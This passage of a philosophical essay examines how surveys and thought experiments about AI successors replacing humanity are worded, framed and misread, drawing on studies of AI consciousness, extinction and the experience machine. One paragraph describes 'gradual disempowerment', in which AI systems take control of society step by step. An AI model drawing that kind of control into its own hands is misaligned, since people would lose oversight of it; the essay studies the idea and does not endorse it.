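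The result depends on how we draw the groups. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like utilitarianism. In both cases, it permits the swaps.

We could also group humans and supers by their values. Suppose one group contains every human and super who cares about friendship, knowledge and music, and the other contains supers with alien values. Each group would get half the resources, because each includes supers who can use them equally well. But the group that shares our values would have the most well-being if all its resources went to supers, so its humans would get nothing. Grouping by values therefore protects value continuity but not biological continuity, which the formula can protect if we group by species.

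Hong suggests that a division between groups matters if it helps explain large differences in well-being, as the division between humans and supers does. He thinks a group can also matter without such differences, as Cantonese speakers in China can even if they are as well off as everyone else. He also thinks we can't decide which groups matter without relying on our judgments about who should get what. So a reader can't use the theory to find out whether species matters, because applying it already requires an answer.

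*Eigenism* (2026) defends humanity by appealing to distinctiveness instead of fairness. It opposes flooding the world with billions of interchangeable AIs, and favours integrating new minds into society carefully. This is a reason to object to replacing humans quickly with copies, but much less clearly a reason to object to a slow replacement in which each AI is as distinctive as the person it succeeds and has as many friends.

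### Small steps and accumulated loss

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same series of steps. *Living on a Slippery Slope* describes the general form of a slippery slope argument, in which an action that seems permissible in itself is probably immoral because a series of small, similar steps will probably lead from it to something immoral. The reasoning in Hong's sequence goes the other way, from each step being good to the end being good. Someone who opposes giving the first AI a vote because humans might eventually disappear has already decided that their disappearance would be bad, and the slippery slope argument depends on that judgment rather than supporting it.

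Each step can also change the people who decide whether to take the next one. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. As *Slippery Slopes and the Alien Explanation* (2024) retells the story, he would refuse it even for a million dollars, but he accepts a million for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again. If each pill removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, half of it is gone after 69 pills, and he is much less troubled by murder when he considers the 70th than he was when he took the first.

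For the same reason, a chain of approving generations guarantees very little. "Better than" is transitive as long as we judge by one standard, as Hong does, but approval isn't transitive because each generation judges by its own standard. Parents can approve of their children, who approve of theirs, and so on for forty generations, even though the first generation would be appalled by the last. If each generation kept 98% of what its parents cared about, only about 45% would remain after forty generations (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45).

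Loss can also build up unnoticed when the judge stays the same. Suppose Anna, the invented respondent who takes off 30 points when AIs with our values replace humans, watches 100 such AIs replace 100 humans one at a time. If each replacement lowers her rating by 0.3 points and she rounds each loss to the nearest whole point, she will report no loss each time. A researcher who asked only about the individual steps would conclude that biology doesn't matter to her. Asking her to compare the first population directly with the last would reveal the 30-point loss. If she saw no difference in that comparison either, there would be much better evidence that biology doesn't matter to her.

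The researcher could also ask her about populations in between. As with the token settlements, her answers would help show whether she cares about the survival of the species, the number of humans or their power.

The direct comparison can mislead too, because people may recoil from the last population only because it is unfamiliar. Small steps give them time to get to know the newcomers, which may rid them of a prejudice or lead them to drop a sound objection. To tell these apart, we can ask whether those who changed their minds learned anything that would have persuaded them at the start.

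With AI, people may never compare the beginning with the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control of society to AI bit by bit instead of in a sudden takeover. A company might hand its accounts to an AI, and a ministry might hand over its planning, each for good reasons, without anyone deciding how much control to give up overall. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* argues that such worries can be reasonable, because a first step sometimes leads to a later one that would not otherwise have happened. Some steps also take away people's power to refuse the next one. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives the example of people who let their government monitor all communications and then can't organise against a military coup.

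People who fear such a slope can choose a line in advance, such as a guaranteed human veto over certain decisions, without showing that the first step past it would be much worse than the last step before it. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50.

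## Do people answer the case as it is described?

A thought experiment isolates a feature only if readers accept its stipulations. As with uploads, a reader who doubts that the AIs are conscious may give a low score that looks like a preference for biology. Other readers accept a stipulation but can't imagine it, or fill the gaps in a short description with details they remember from films.

Some stipulations are harder to imagine than others. Philosophers who study fiction have noticed that readers accept strange facts, such as a ring that makes its wearer invisible, more easily than strange values, such as a world where it is kind to torture guests. One explanation is that imagining a value draws on our feelings, which we control less well than our thoughts. Another is that readers are wary of imagining such values because attitudes from a story can carry over into life. Both explanations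 suggest that readers will judge the smell composers unfairly, because a reader can picture a symphony of smells without being able to imagine that it is worth forty years of work.

### Doubts about consciousness

Ladak and Caviola's *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* tested how readily people would believe that a very human-like AI has experiences, in five experiments with 3,455 people. More than 1,000 Americans took part in the main experiment, which Caviola describes in PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*. They imagined living in 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on an hour-long video call. She is friendly, a little shy at first, and talks about her dreams. They learn that she is an AI only after the call.

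Each participant read one of six descriptions of Emma and rated from 0 to 100 the extent to which Emma has real feelings. Participants also rated some familiar beings on this scale, and the average was close to 100 for a human, a little lower for a chimpanzee, about 45 for an ant and about 10 for ChatGPT.

| Description of Emma | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An AI that looks and behaves like a human on a video call | Just above ChatGPT |
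| The same, and all experts agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| The same, and you have formed a strong bond with her over a year | Slightly higher, but below the ant |
| The same, and she is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below the ant |
| The same, and she has a lifelike robotic body | Level with the ant |
| A childhood friend whose neurons surgeons replaced with chips, one at a time | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

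The fourth Emma is effectively an upload, though she isn't called one, and people still thought she had less feeling than an insect. A researcher who asks the public about a world of conscious uploads should therefore expect many people to imagine a world with very little consciousness.

Ladak and Caviola told participants that experts agreed about Emma, but not that the experts were right, so someone could accept everything in the description and still think she felt nothing. It is also unclear whether the childhood friend did best because of her human past, her living body, or her confirmation at every stage of the surgery that she feels the same. The averages for the more advanced Emmas combine many very low ratings with other very high ones, so perhaps few participants thought of them as equal to an ant.

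In another experiment, researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine computer simulations of whole human beings, and told them that these digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological ones. Participants then rated the digital humans' capacity for suffering compared with a typical human's. Anyone who accepted the description should have answered 100, but the average was 54. The average was 87 for chimpanzees, which the researchers had also described as having a human capacity for suffering. Participants were thus much more willing to accept this claim about chimpanzees, for whom it is doubtful, than about digital humans.

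On another scale, where 100 meant as bad as harming a typical human, participants rated harming a digital human at 44 and harming a chimpanzee at 84. Each extra point for the capacity to suffer went with about 0.65 extra points for the badness of harm. If that relationship held up to 100, full acceptance of the stipulation would raise digital humans' suffering rating from 54 to 100 and their harm rating by about 30 points (46 × 0.65), to about 74. By this rough estimate, disbelief accounts for more than half of the 56-point gap between digital and biological humans. The remaining 26 points could come from attachment to biology or from imprecise answers, which tend to make such a relationship look weaker than it is.

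Some of the participants then discussed digital humans with the language model GPT-4o, which argued that harming one was as bad as harming a biological person. After four exchanges, their average rating of digital humans' capacity to suffer had risen by 10 points, and their rating of how bad it is to harm one by 12.5. The researchers warn that some people may have changed their answers to please them. Still, the change fits better with doubts about the facts than with an attachment to biology, which would have to be weak to shift so far in a few minutes.

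People can also treat an AI well without believing that it feels anything. Caviola told PRISM about a game in which Americans could earn five cents by pressing a button that made a chatbot plead with them to stop hurting it. Most of them rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, but on average they pressed the button in only 1.4 of three rounds. Many said they didn't want to be the kind of person who would press it. So readers who judge AI successors favorably may not have accepted that the successors are conscious.

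Experts find the stipulation easier to believe. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They asked about computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create them. Caviola and Saad warn that people who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to believe in them.

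By contrast, Caviola told PRISM that only about 23% of the public think AI consciousness is possible in principle. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one is a probability and the other a share of people. Other surveys also make the public look less sceptical. Caviola's essay *AI rights will divide us* cites one in which 38% of Americans said that AIs could one day be sentient and 24% said that they never could. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found that AI researchers and the American public gave the same median date, 2050, for an even chance that conscious AI would exist. Researchers at the University of Waterloo found that two-thirds of people attribute some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Caviola thinks that this last result partly reflects slight uncertainty, because a person who isn't quite sure will choose a number a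 little above zero. So it matters whether people are asked if an AI feels anything at all or if it feels as much as an animal does.

Readers who doubt that the AIs in these cases are conscious have some grounds for it. Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we don't know whether AIs can be conscious, and that we will have built thousands or millions of disputable cases before we do. But when a thought experiment stipulates that its AIs are conscious, readers are meant to set such doubts aside, as physics students do when a problem describes a frictionless slope.

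Doubts about consciousness also make it hard to interpret a question from the Effective Altruism Survey, which polls people in a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Respondents were asked whether most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. About 47% disagreed and 22% agreed. The answer depends on how likely such minds are to exist, how many there would be, whether they would feel anything and how much their experiences would matter. Someone who values a digital life as much as a human one could still disagree because they expect few digital minds. Among people who rated AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. Many of the people most worried about AI therefore think most of the future's expected value lies in non-biological minds, so prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain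 their worry.

### Familiar pictures of AI

Readers who believe that the successors are conscious still have to imagine what they are like, because short cases give few details. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes two scenarios that readers might already have in mind. In Alexander's optimistic scenario, humans and AIs live together for a while, some merge into cyborgs, and the AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they come to prefer robots as lovers. In the pessimistic scenario, a paperclip maximiser kills everybody and turns even the records of human history into paperclips.

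| | Optimistic story | Pessimistic story |
|---|---|---|
| **Consciousness** | Suggested by hopes and dreams | None |
| **Individuality** | Rival factions and great robots of the past | Subroutines that all want paperclips |
| **Art** | Beautiful in its own way | None |
| **Violence** | Humans live on or dwindle peacefully | The AI kills everyone |
| **Memory of humans** | Fond | Erased |

If these five features could vary independently, there would be 32 possible stories, and Alexander tells two of them. If a reader welcomes one and dreads the other, we can't tell which feature made the difference. Stories with other combinations would help, such as one about an artistic and conscious civilisation that began with a massacre, or one about a paperclip maximiser that started work long after humanity had peacefully died out. But some combinations are hard to believe. Alexander suggests that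 art may come mainly from individuals showing off to one another. If so, a single mind with no rivals might have no reason to make art, and readers may not believe a story in which it does.

Alexander never states in his optimistic story that the AIs are conscious. Most readers will assume they are, because the AIs have hopes and argue about politics. If he added that none of them feels anything and left every visible event the same, many readers would turn against the future they had just welcomed.

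The utilitarian critic who compared an AI takeover with an asteroid blames pessimism about unaligned AIs on the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser. This claim rests partly on an informal Twitter poll, which is weak evidence about people who didn't answer it. The critic adds that even a paperclip maximiser could be conscious. It might enjoy making a paperclip as a person might enjoy buying a luxury watch, and a utilitarian should count both pleasures.

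Some of those who replied had reasons for pessimism that did not depend on a stereotype of AI as a cartoon villain. One commenter traced the pessimism to the theory that intelligence is just skill at achieving goals, though the commenter expected this theory to be wrong. On this theory, joy, curiosity and friendship are things humans happen to aim at, so an AI could be far more intelligent than we are and have none of them.

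The alignment researcher who proposed the model of a thousand moral outlooks gave a different reason. In animals, the same brain has to act and learn, and pain and pleasure may exist because they help it do both. Developers usually train an AI system by gradient descent, which adjusts the system from outside after it has acted, so it may never need anything like pain. The researcher guessed there was about a 20% chance that something like this was right.

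The critic and the researcher argued at length before it became clear that they had been imagining different AIs. The critic used "unaligned" to mean the AIs that companies would build anyway, trained to be helpful but with wants of their own, much like employees who don't share all their employer's wishes. The researcher replied that such AIs sounded like a fairly successful attempt at alignment, and that the two might then agree. If people who know the subject well can argue for so long about different things, a survey respondent who reads two sentences about "AIs with alien values" may well imagine something other than what the question was meant to describe.

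### What does "shares our values" mean?

If a thought experiment describes AIs that share "our values", each reader must decide whose values these are. A nun may imagine AIs that pray, and a biologist may imagine AIs that study beetles. If both give the future 60 points, they are scoring different futures, and each might score the other's much lower. Listing the AIs' values can avoid this, but then most readers will find a value on the list that they don't share.

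The AIs might also hold the values people have now, or the values people would have after reflection. Suppose most people now want humanity to continue but would, after enough thought, come to see this wish as a prejudice. AIs with our present values would then want humans to exist, while AIs with our reflected values would not mind if we were gone. Reflection might instead strengthen the wish. If an author writes "after reflection" without saying what people would conclude, successionists and their opponents can each imagine the result they expect.

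If our values include wanting humans to exist, there may be something wrong with every case in which AIs that share them replace us.

1. People want humanity to continue.
2. AIs that share our values would want this too.
3. AIs that ran the world could keep a human population alive and well at little cost.
4. So they would do so, and there would not be a world with such AIs and no humans.

Readers who notice the problem have to reject some part of the description, and the easiest part is the claim about shared values. They may reason that if humans are gone, the AIs can't have cared much about us. They will then give a low score to AIs they imagine as having alien values, and the researcher will record it as attachment to biology.

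The objection holds only if people value the continuation of humanity as well as their own survival, and the thought experiment was supposed to discover whether they do. AIs that shared only our wish not to die would protect everyone now living, but they would have no reason to mind if people stopped having children. Suppose someone gives 90 points to a future of humans and 90 to a future of AIs with the same values. AIs that shared this person's values would be content to see humanity end, so the case is consistent. Anna, the invented respondent, takes off 30 points if there are no humans. AIs that shared her values would do the same, and would try to keep humanity going. The case is therefore inconsistent for exactly the people whose attachment to biology it is meant to measure.

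One reply is that humans may have died out without the AIs choosing it. A virus might have killed everyone before the AIs could stop it. Or people might have lost interest in having children, as in Alexander's optimistic story, and the AIs might have valued human freedom too much to interfere. Governments that worry about falling birth rates don't force anyone to have children either. The case also needs a reason why the AIs don't use stored DNA to bring humans back. Perhaps they are keeping a promise to the last generation, which asked them not to.

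This reply removes the contradiction, because the AIs can share our values, miss us and still live in a world without us. But every new detail gives readers something else to doubt, and a virus brings back the mass death that Shiller's peaceful version had avoided.

Another solution is to stipulate that the AIs share all our values except the wish for humanity to continue. The humans in the comparison must then lack that wish too, or the two groups would differ in a value as well as in biology. In both futures, the inhabitants love the same kinds of things, such as their friends, their children and their music, but don't care whether humanity survives. If a reader still prefers the future with humans, neither a missing value nor a contradiction can explain the preference.

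### Measuring ignored stipulations

Researchers can check whether readers accept a stipulation by asking them to explain their answers. Dan Weijers did this with the experience machine, a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine can give you any experiences you like while you float in a tank, believing they are real. People are reluctant to use it, and many philosophers have concluded from this that we want more from life than pleasant experiences.

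Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave different versions of the case to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (about 84%) refused to connect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused had rejected a stipulation, as people do when they worry that the machine might break down even though the case says that it works perfectly. A further 10% had added something that the case did not contain. Another 9% disliked having to come out every two years, as Nozick's version requires. This last group had understood the case, but their reason had little to do with whether reality matters.

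If we remove the people who rejected a stipulation (about 22) and those who added something (about 7), 37 of the 66 refusals remain. Adding the 13 students who would connect gives 50 people, of whom 74% refuse, so Nozick still has a majority, though a smaller one. The calculation is rough because it includes all 13 students who would connect, regardless of their reasons. Weijers also acknowledges that the reasons people write down may not have caused their choice.

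Researchers can find it difficult to decide which reasons to dismiss. Weijers counted answers that called the experience machine scary or unnatural as signs of an overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it. Studies of succession would face the same problem. A researcher who discards answers that reject AI successors as unnatural may be discarding evidence of the attachment to biology that the study was meant to detect.

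Philosophical training doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes. The encyclopedia reports a study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality rejected or added to the description, compared with 39% of the laypeople. It also mentions a philosopher who argued in 2016 that the machine could not provide the pleasures of friendship because artificial intelligence was too primitive, although Nozick stipulates that the machine can.

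Weijers also wrote a version meant to avoid such distortions, including people's preference for keeping the life they have, which Felipe De Brigard had tested by telling people they were already in the machine. In this version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must choose one permanently. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. About 55% of the students said he should choose the machine.

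In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that people who value reality might still give it up for a much more enjoyable life. He rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and repeated that the machine would never malfunction. Of 81 people, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Similarly, people who value human biology may still favor Shiller's artificial creatures because the creatures would have better lives. But Rowland's participants had to choose one life or the other, so even a very slight preference for reality would have been enough to produce his result.

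Researchers designing a survey about succession could borrow from both studies. They would describe humans and AIs as having equally good lives, repeat the important stipulations and ask respondents for their reasons. Afterwards, they would ask respondents what they thought the AIs cared about, whether they had pictured anyone being killed, and how likely they thought the AIs were to be conscious. Dropping everyone who doubted that the AIs were conscious could bias the results, because the remaining respondents might include unusually many science fiction fans, who also tend to approve of uploading.

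Researchers could instead correct the scores. If a respondent scores a world without experience at 0, researchers can divide the respondent's score for the AIs by the probability the respondent gives that the AIs are conscious. Ben gives AIs with our values 20 points. If he thought there was a two-in-three chance that they were conscious, his corrected score would be 20 ÷ (2/3) = 30, and he would still prefer the humans by 60 points.

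## How much do wording, order and the starting point change the answers?

Readers can accept every stipulation of a case and still change their verdict when the same events are described differently. This is a framing effect. Bernard Williams's "The Self and the Future" (1970) describes a single series of events in two ways. Philosophy Experiments adapts the paper as an online activity, *You're Being Tortured in the Morning*.

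In one telling, A and B enter a machine that moves A's memories and character into B's body, and B's into A's. Beforehand, A learns that the experimenters will give $100,000 to one body and torture the other, and A has to choose, on selfish grounds, which gets which. Whoever wakes up in B's body will remember A's life, so A and B appear to have swapped bodies, and it seems obvious that A should choose the money for B's body.

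In the other version, a man says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first wipe your memory, then that he will also change your character, give you false memories, and copy those memories from a real person. Finally, he says that he will give that person your memories. None of these additions seems a reason to stop dreading the pain, yet together they describe what happened to A.

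Williams pointed out that the man keeps saying "you" and hardly mentions the other person. This wording presupposes that the victim will still be the person he is addressing, which is the point in dispute. Williams concluded that a self-interested A should send the pain to the other body, but he called this choice risky.

The wording of a story about succession often assumes an answer to whether people survive. One author might write that in 2300 humanity moves out of its bodies and into computers. Another might write that in 2300 machines destroy every human being and then run programs that resemble the dead. Both could be describing the same events. "Moves" implies that people survive and "the dead" implies that they don't, so a reader who welcomes one story and dreads the other may have no settled view about biology. A fairer version would say that machines record and destroy every brain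 and that computers then run the recordings.

### The three-outcome question

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) measured how much small changes to a case affect judgments about human extinction. Their main samples totalled 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. The researchers then adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and lowered the deaths in the less deadly disaster from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

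Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which was greater, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the difference between 80% and 100% dying. People who chose the second difference count as finding extinction uniquely bad. The table gives their share in each version.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
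|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Plain, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the sterility version, nobody is killed. When a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, those deaths are so terrible that killing the other 20% may seem to add little. Without the deaths, more people notice that only one outcome has a next generation. The effect was large in Britain but smaller in America, where it just missed statistical significance. If the same holds for stories about AI, a massacre will distract readers from what comes afterwards, and a peaceful version may make them care more about who the successors are. The sterility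 version is still harsher than Shiller's dwindling, because nobody agreed to become sterile.

Schubert and colleagues used zebras because they expected people to feel less strongly for the individual victims. But the zebra result would also fit if people think of zebras as a species and of humans as individuals. If so, grief for eight billion people could be hiding some concern for the human species in the plain version.

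The reminder comes closest to a pure change of framing. Participants read that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. They could have worked most of this out themselves, though some may have doubted that recovery was possible. In a blog post about the study, Schubert (2019) concludes that the public's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable".

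The utopia version changes the facts as well as the emphasis, because humanity goes on to live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 26 points higher with this version than with the reminder, so people care how good the lost future would have been. But this version also says that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. AIs that shared our values would keep both, and the study can't show how many people would still find extinction uniquely bad in that case.

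The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including a third of the Oxford students who read the plain version. When all the British participants who read each version are counted, the figures still differ widely, at 19% for the plain version and 67% for the utopia.

Nobody takes humanity's place in any of these versions, so the study compares a human future with an empty one. A further version could say that everyone becomes sterile and AIs with our values build the utopia instead. If far fewer people then found extinction uniquely bad, that would mean they had mainly objected to losing the utopia, whereas little change in the share would mean they wanted humans to live in it.

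As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which people judge a world where AIs have replaced humanity. The surveys on uploading come closest, but they use a story about one scientist. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of people in three American and Chinese samples thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Their questions mention AI only as a possible cause of extinction, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics.

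### Earlier questions and second thoughts

People's answers may also depend on what else a researcher asks. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. A different group of Americans ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Similarly, a person asked only about succession may call the end of humanity a terrible loss, but still rank it below many other losses when asked to compare them.

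In another of their experiments, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half of them had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The median threshold was 20% without the earlier question and 9.5% with it. Yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority when they compared it with healthcare and other issues. The effect depended on the kind of question, so a study of succession shouldn't rely on just one kind. Researchers could combine ratings with Christiano's question about how much extinction risk people would accept.

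Reflection can change answers too. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with 5,776 people on how to compare populations of different sizes. Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and higher average welfare. Because they cared about the average, they approved of adding suffering people to a miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for higher total welfare.

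This could easily mislead a researcher studying succession. Suppose one future has a billion humans with 8 units of welfare each, and another has 10 billion AIs with 7 units each. The humans have the higher average, but the AIs have the higher total, 70 billion units compared with 8 billion. If reflection makes people care more about totals, they will favour the AIs, and the researcher may think that these people have overcome an attachment to biology. Giving both futures the same population and the same welfare per individual would prevent this mistake.

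Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reflective answer may not be a person's real view, because someone who thinks longer may simply give more weight to things that are easy to add up, such as total welfare, than to things that aren't, such as the worth of keeping a particular species or culture.

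### Whatever is already there

The starting point also influences the answers. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. In one of their examples, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their own service, and 5.8% preferred the first group's.

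To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test. If people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they reject that too, they must think that our present intelligence is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they need to explain it, and if they can't, we should suspect bias. Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. For example, the United States might do better with metric units but still be right to avoid the cost of switching.

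Bostrom and Ord's reversal test doesn't transfer easily to succession. The share of intelligent beings on Earth who are biological is already about 100%, so nobody can propose raising it. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test is less conclusive about very large changes. Their double reversal test, which starts from a different state of affairs, is more useful here. In it, a poison in the water damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless somebody adds new poison. Hardly anyone would add it. Anyone who wouldn't has accepted the same higher intelligence that seemed objectionable as a change from today.

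De Brigard's study of the experience machine also reversed the starting point. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. When participants were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality. That fell to 13% when they were told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and was 50% when they were told they were really millionaire artists in Monaco.

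By comparison, about 84% of Weijers's students refused to enter the machine. If people cared only about contact with reality, a similar share should have wanted to leave it. De Brigard concluded that many of us are reluctant to give up the life we know, whether or not it is real. But Rowland objects that the machine is now the status quo in the reversed story, so any bias favours staying in it. A fair estimate would need answers from both starting points.

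The reluctance to unplug may also be sensible. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships. A woman who has spent thirty years with a husband in the program has a reason to stay that is neither laziness nor fear. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) mentions risk aversion as another influence, since people who unplug can't be sure what life outside will be like.

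A change that looks like rewording can alter the case itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. A pill sounds more ordinary than a tank with electrodes, but it also lets you go on living among real people, and participants may have been responding to that instead of the wording.

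### A digital civilisation asked to give way

In most cases of succession, humans are there first and AIs are the newcomers, but we can reverse the roles. In the year 3000, a digital civilisation covers the Earth. Its members are conscious, and they love their friends, bring up children and play music. The humans who built it died of old age seven centuries earlier, after a fungus had made everyone sterile. The fungus is now gone, and the digital people could raise new humans from recorded genomes. Somebody proposes that they do this, create no more digital minds, and gradually leave the Earth to the humans. There would be as many humans as there are digital people now, with the same values and equally good lives, and everyone is willing. Would the change make the world better, worse or neither?

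A researcher would ask this question alongside the usual one, in which humans willingly decline in number and leave the Earth to digital people who share their values.

| Humans give way to digital people | Digital people give way to humans | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Better | The reader prefers humans, whoever was there first |
| Worse | Worse | The reader wants the existing civilisation to stay |
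| Better | Worse | The reader prefers digital people |
| Better | Better | The reader welcomes change, or has misread a question |
| Neither | Neither | Neither bodies nor the starting point matter to the reader |

Scores can separate two motives. Anna, the invented respondent, takes off 30 points when AIs with our values replace humans. Suppose b of these points are for human biology and s are for keeping whoever is already there, so b + s = 30. In the reversed case, where humans replace digital people, the motives conflict and her score changes by b − s. If it rises by 10, then b = 20 and s = 10. If it falls by 30, then b = 0, and her apparent attachment to biology was entirely attachment to the existing civilisation. If it rises by 30, then s = 0, and the starting point made no difference.

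A reader who sides with the humans both times may not value biology as such. They may be loyal to their own group, or doubt that the digital people feel anything. Readers may also see the humans' return as restitution, especially if they suspect that the machines drove humanity out, which is why a fungus is to blame in the story.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that the preference behind the pattern "worse, worse" can be fully rational, even though it looks like status quo bias. His first example is the Coca-Cola Company, which replaced its drink in 1985 with a sweeter one that had done better in blind tastings. Customers were angry because the company had withdrawn the old drink, not because they disliked the new one. Nebel defends the view that it is rational to favour valuable things that exist, which is close to Cohen's conservatism.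 A man who wouldn't exchange his old dog for the neighbour's healthier one can admit that he would have refused the opposite exchange if he had owned the other dog, because he would be applying the same principle in both cases.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people who won't trade a mug they have just received may have become fond of it, and that this is not irrational. But they add that an ethical judgment should do more than reflect what someone happens to like.

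A bias and a reasonable attachment would produce the same answers, so a researcher needs another case to tell them apart. The case could involve two plans to settle an uninhabited planet, one with humans and one with digital people, where neither population exists yet. Half of the participants read that the human plan is "the current plan", and the other half read that the digital plan is. If people favour whichever plan has the label, Nebel's reason can't justify their preference, because there is no existing civilisation to preserve. If the label makes no difference but people still want to protect an existing civilisation of either kind, bias is a much less convincing explanation.

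### Heirs, descendants and the extinct

A single word can suggest facts that a case never stated. Suppose that the last human dies peacefully in 2600, and AIs with our values carry on. Saying that the AIs *replaced* us makes it sound as if we were swapped out like a worn part. Calling them our *descendants* makes them sound like family. Calling them our *heirs* suggests that we died in our own time and that they have a right to what we left. Calling the event the *extinction* of humanity will make many readers think of a catastrophe such as an asteroid strike.

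Some evidence supports the last association. In one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, most participants assumed that human extinction would come through a catastrophe involving great suffering. Asking the public about "extinction by AI" is therefore likely to measure their horror of killing. When Hendrycks warns of "human extinction" and successionists speak of a "rightful heir", they may disagree about what would happen as well as how good it would be.

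Writers on the same side also choose different words for different purposes. Shiller uses the blunt word "extinction" in his thesis, but he calls the AIs who would keep the last humans company their "artificial progeny" and describes the choice as one between artificial and natural children. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes similar language from Moravec, who called future machines our progeny, and from Sutton, who compared AIs to children whom we teach and then let go. Hanson's argument also depends heavily on the word "descendants".

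A reader may reasonably respond differently to "heirs" and "extinction", because the words can suggest different things about violence or consent. To test for this, an author can state in both versions that nobody died early and everyone agreed, and change only the word. If the reader's verdict still changes, the word itself is responsible.

Describing an outcome as a gain or a loss can have a similar effect. In a famous experiment that Bostrom and Ord retell, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme that will certainly save 200 of them and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of people when it was described this way, but by only 22% when they were told that 400 people would die under it. An author could write that AIs will preserve two-thirds of what we value or that they will destroy a third of it.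 Many more readers would probably accept the future under the first description, though both describe the same outcome.

### Explaining the other side's view

Each side explains why the other believes what it does. Shiller treats attachment to humanity as an understandable bias, but doesn't think it has any weighty justification. He also sees something selfish in the fear that AIs will outgrow our control.

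Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) directs the suspicion at successionists. Kulveit thinks that people in AI are uncomfortable building something they know is dangerous, have learned to associate technology with progress, and feel sad that machines may make them obsolete. Seeing replacement as a noble destiny removes this conflict. Culture already contains ideas that support this view, including contempt for humans as "just apes", the fight against prejudice, and the belief that AIs are our children.

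Kulveit says that other beliefs would ease the same conflict. An engineer could decide that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. So the theory may explain why engineers want a comforting belief without explaining why a few choose successionism. One reader commented that someone could write a very similar essay about the AI safety movement, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about how ideas of AI doom spread.

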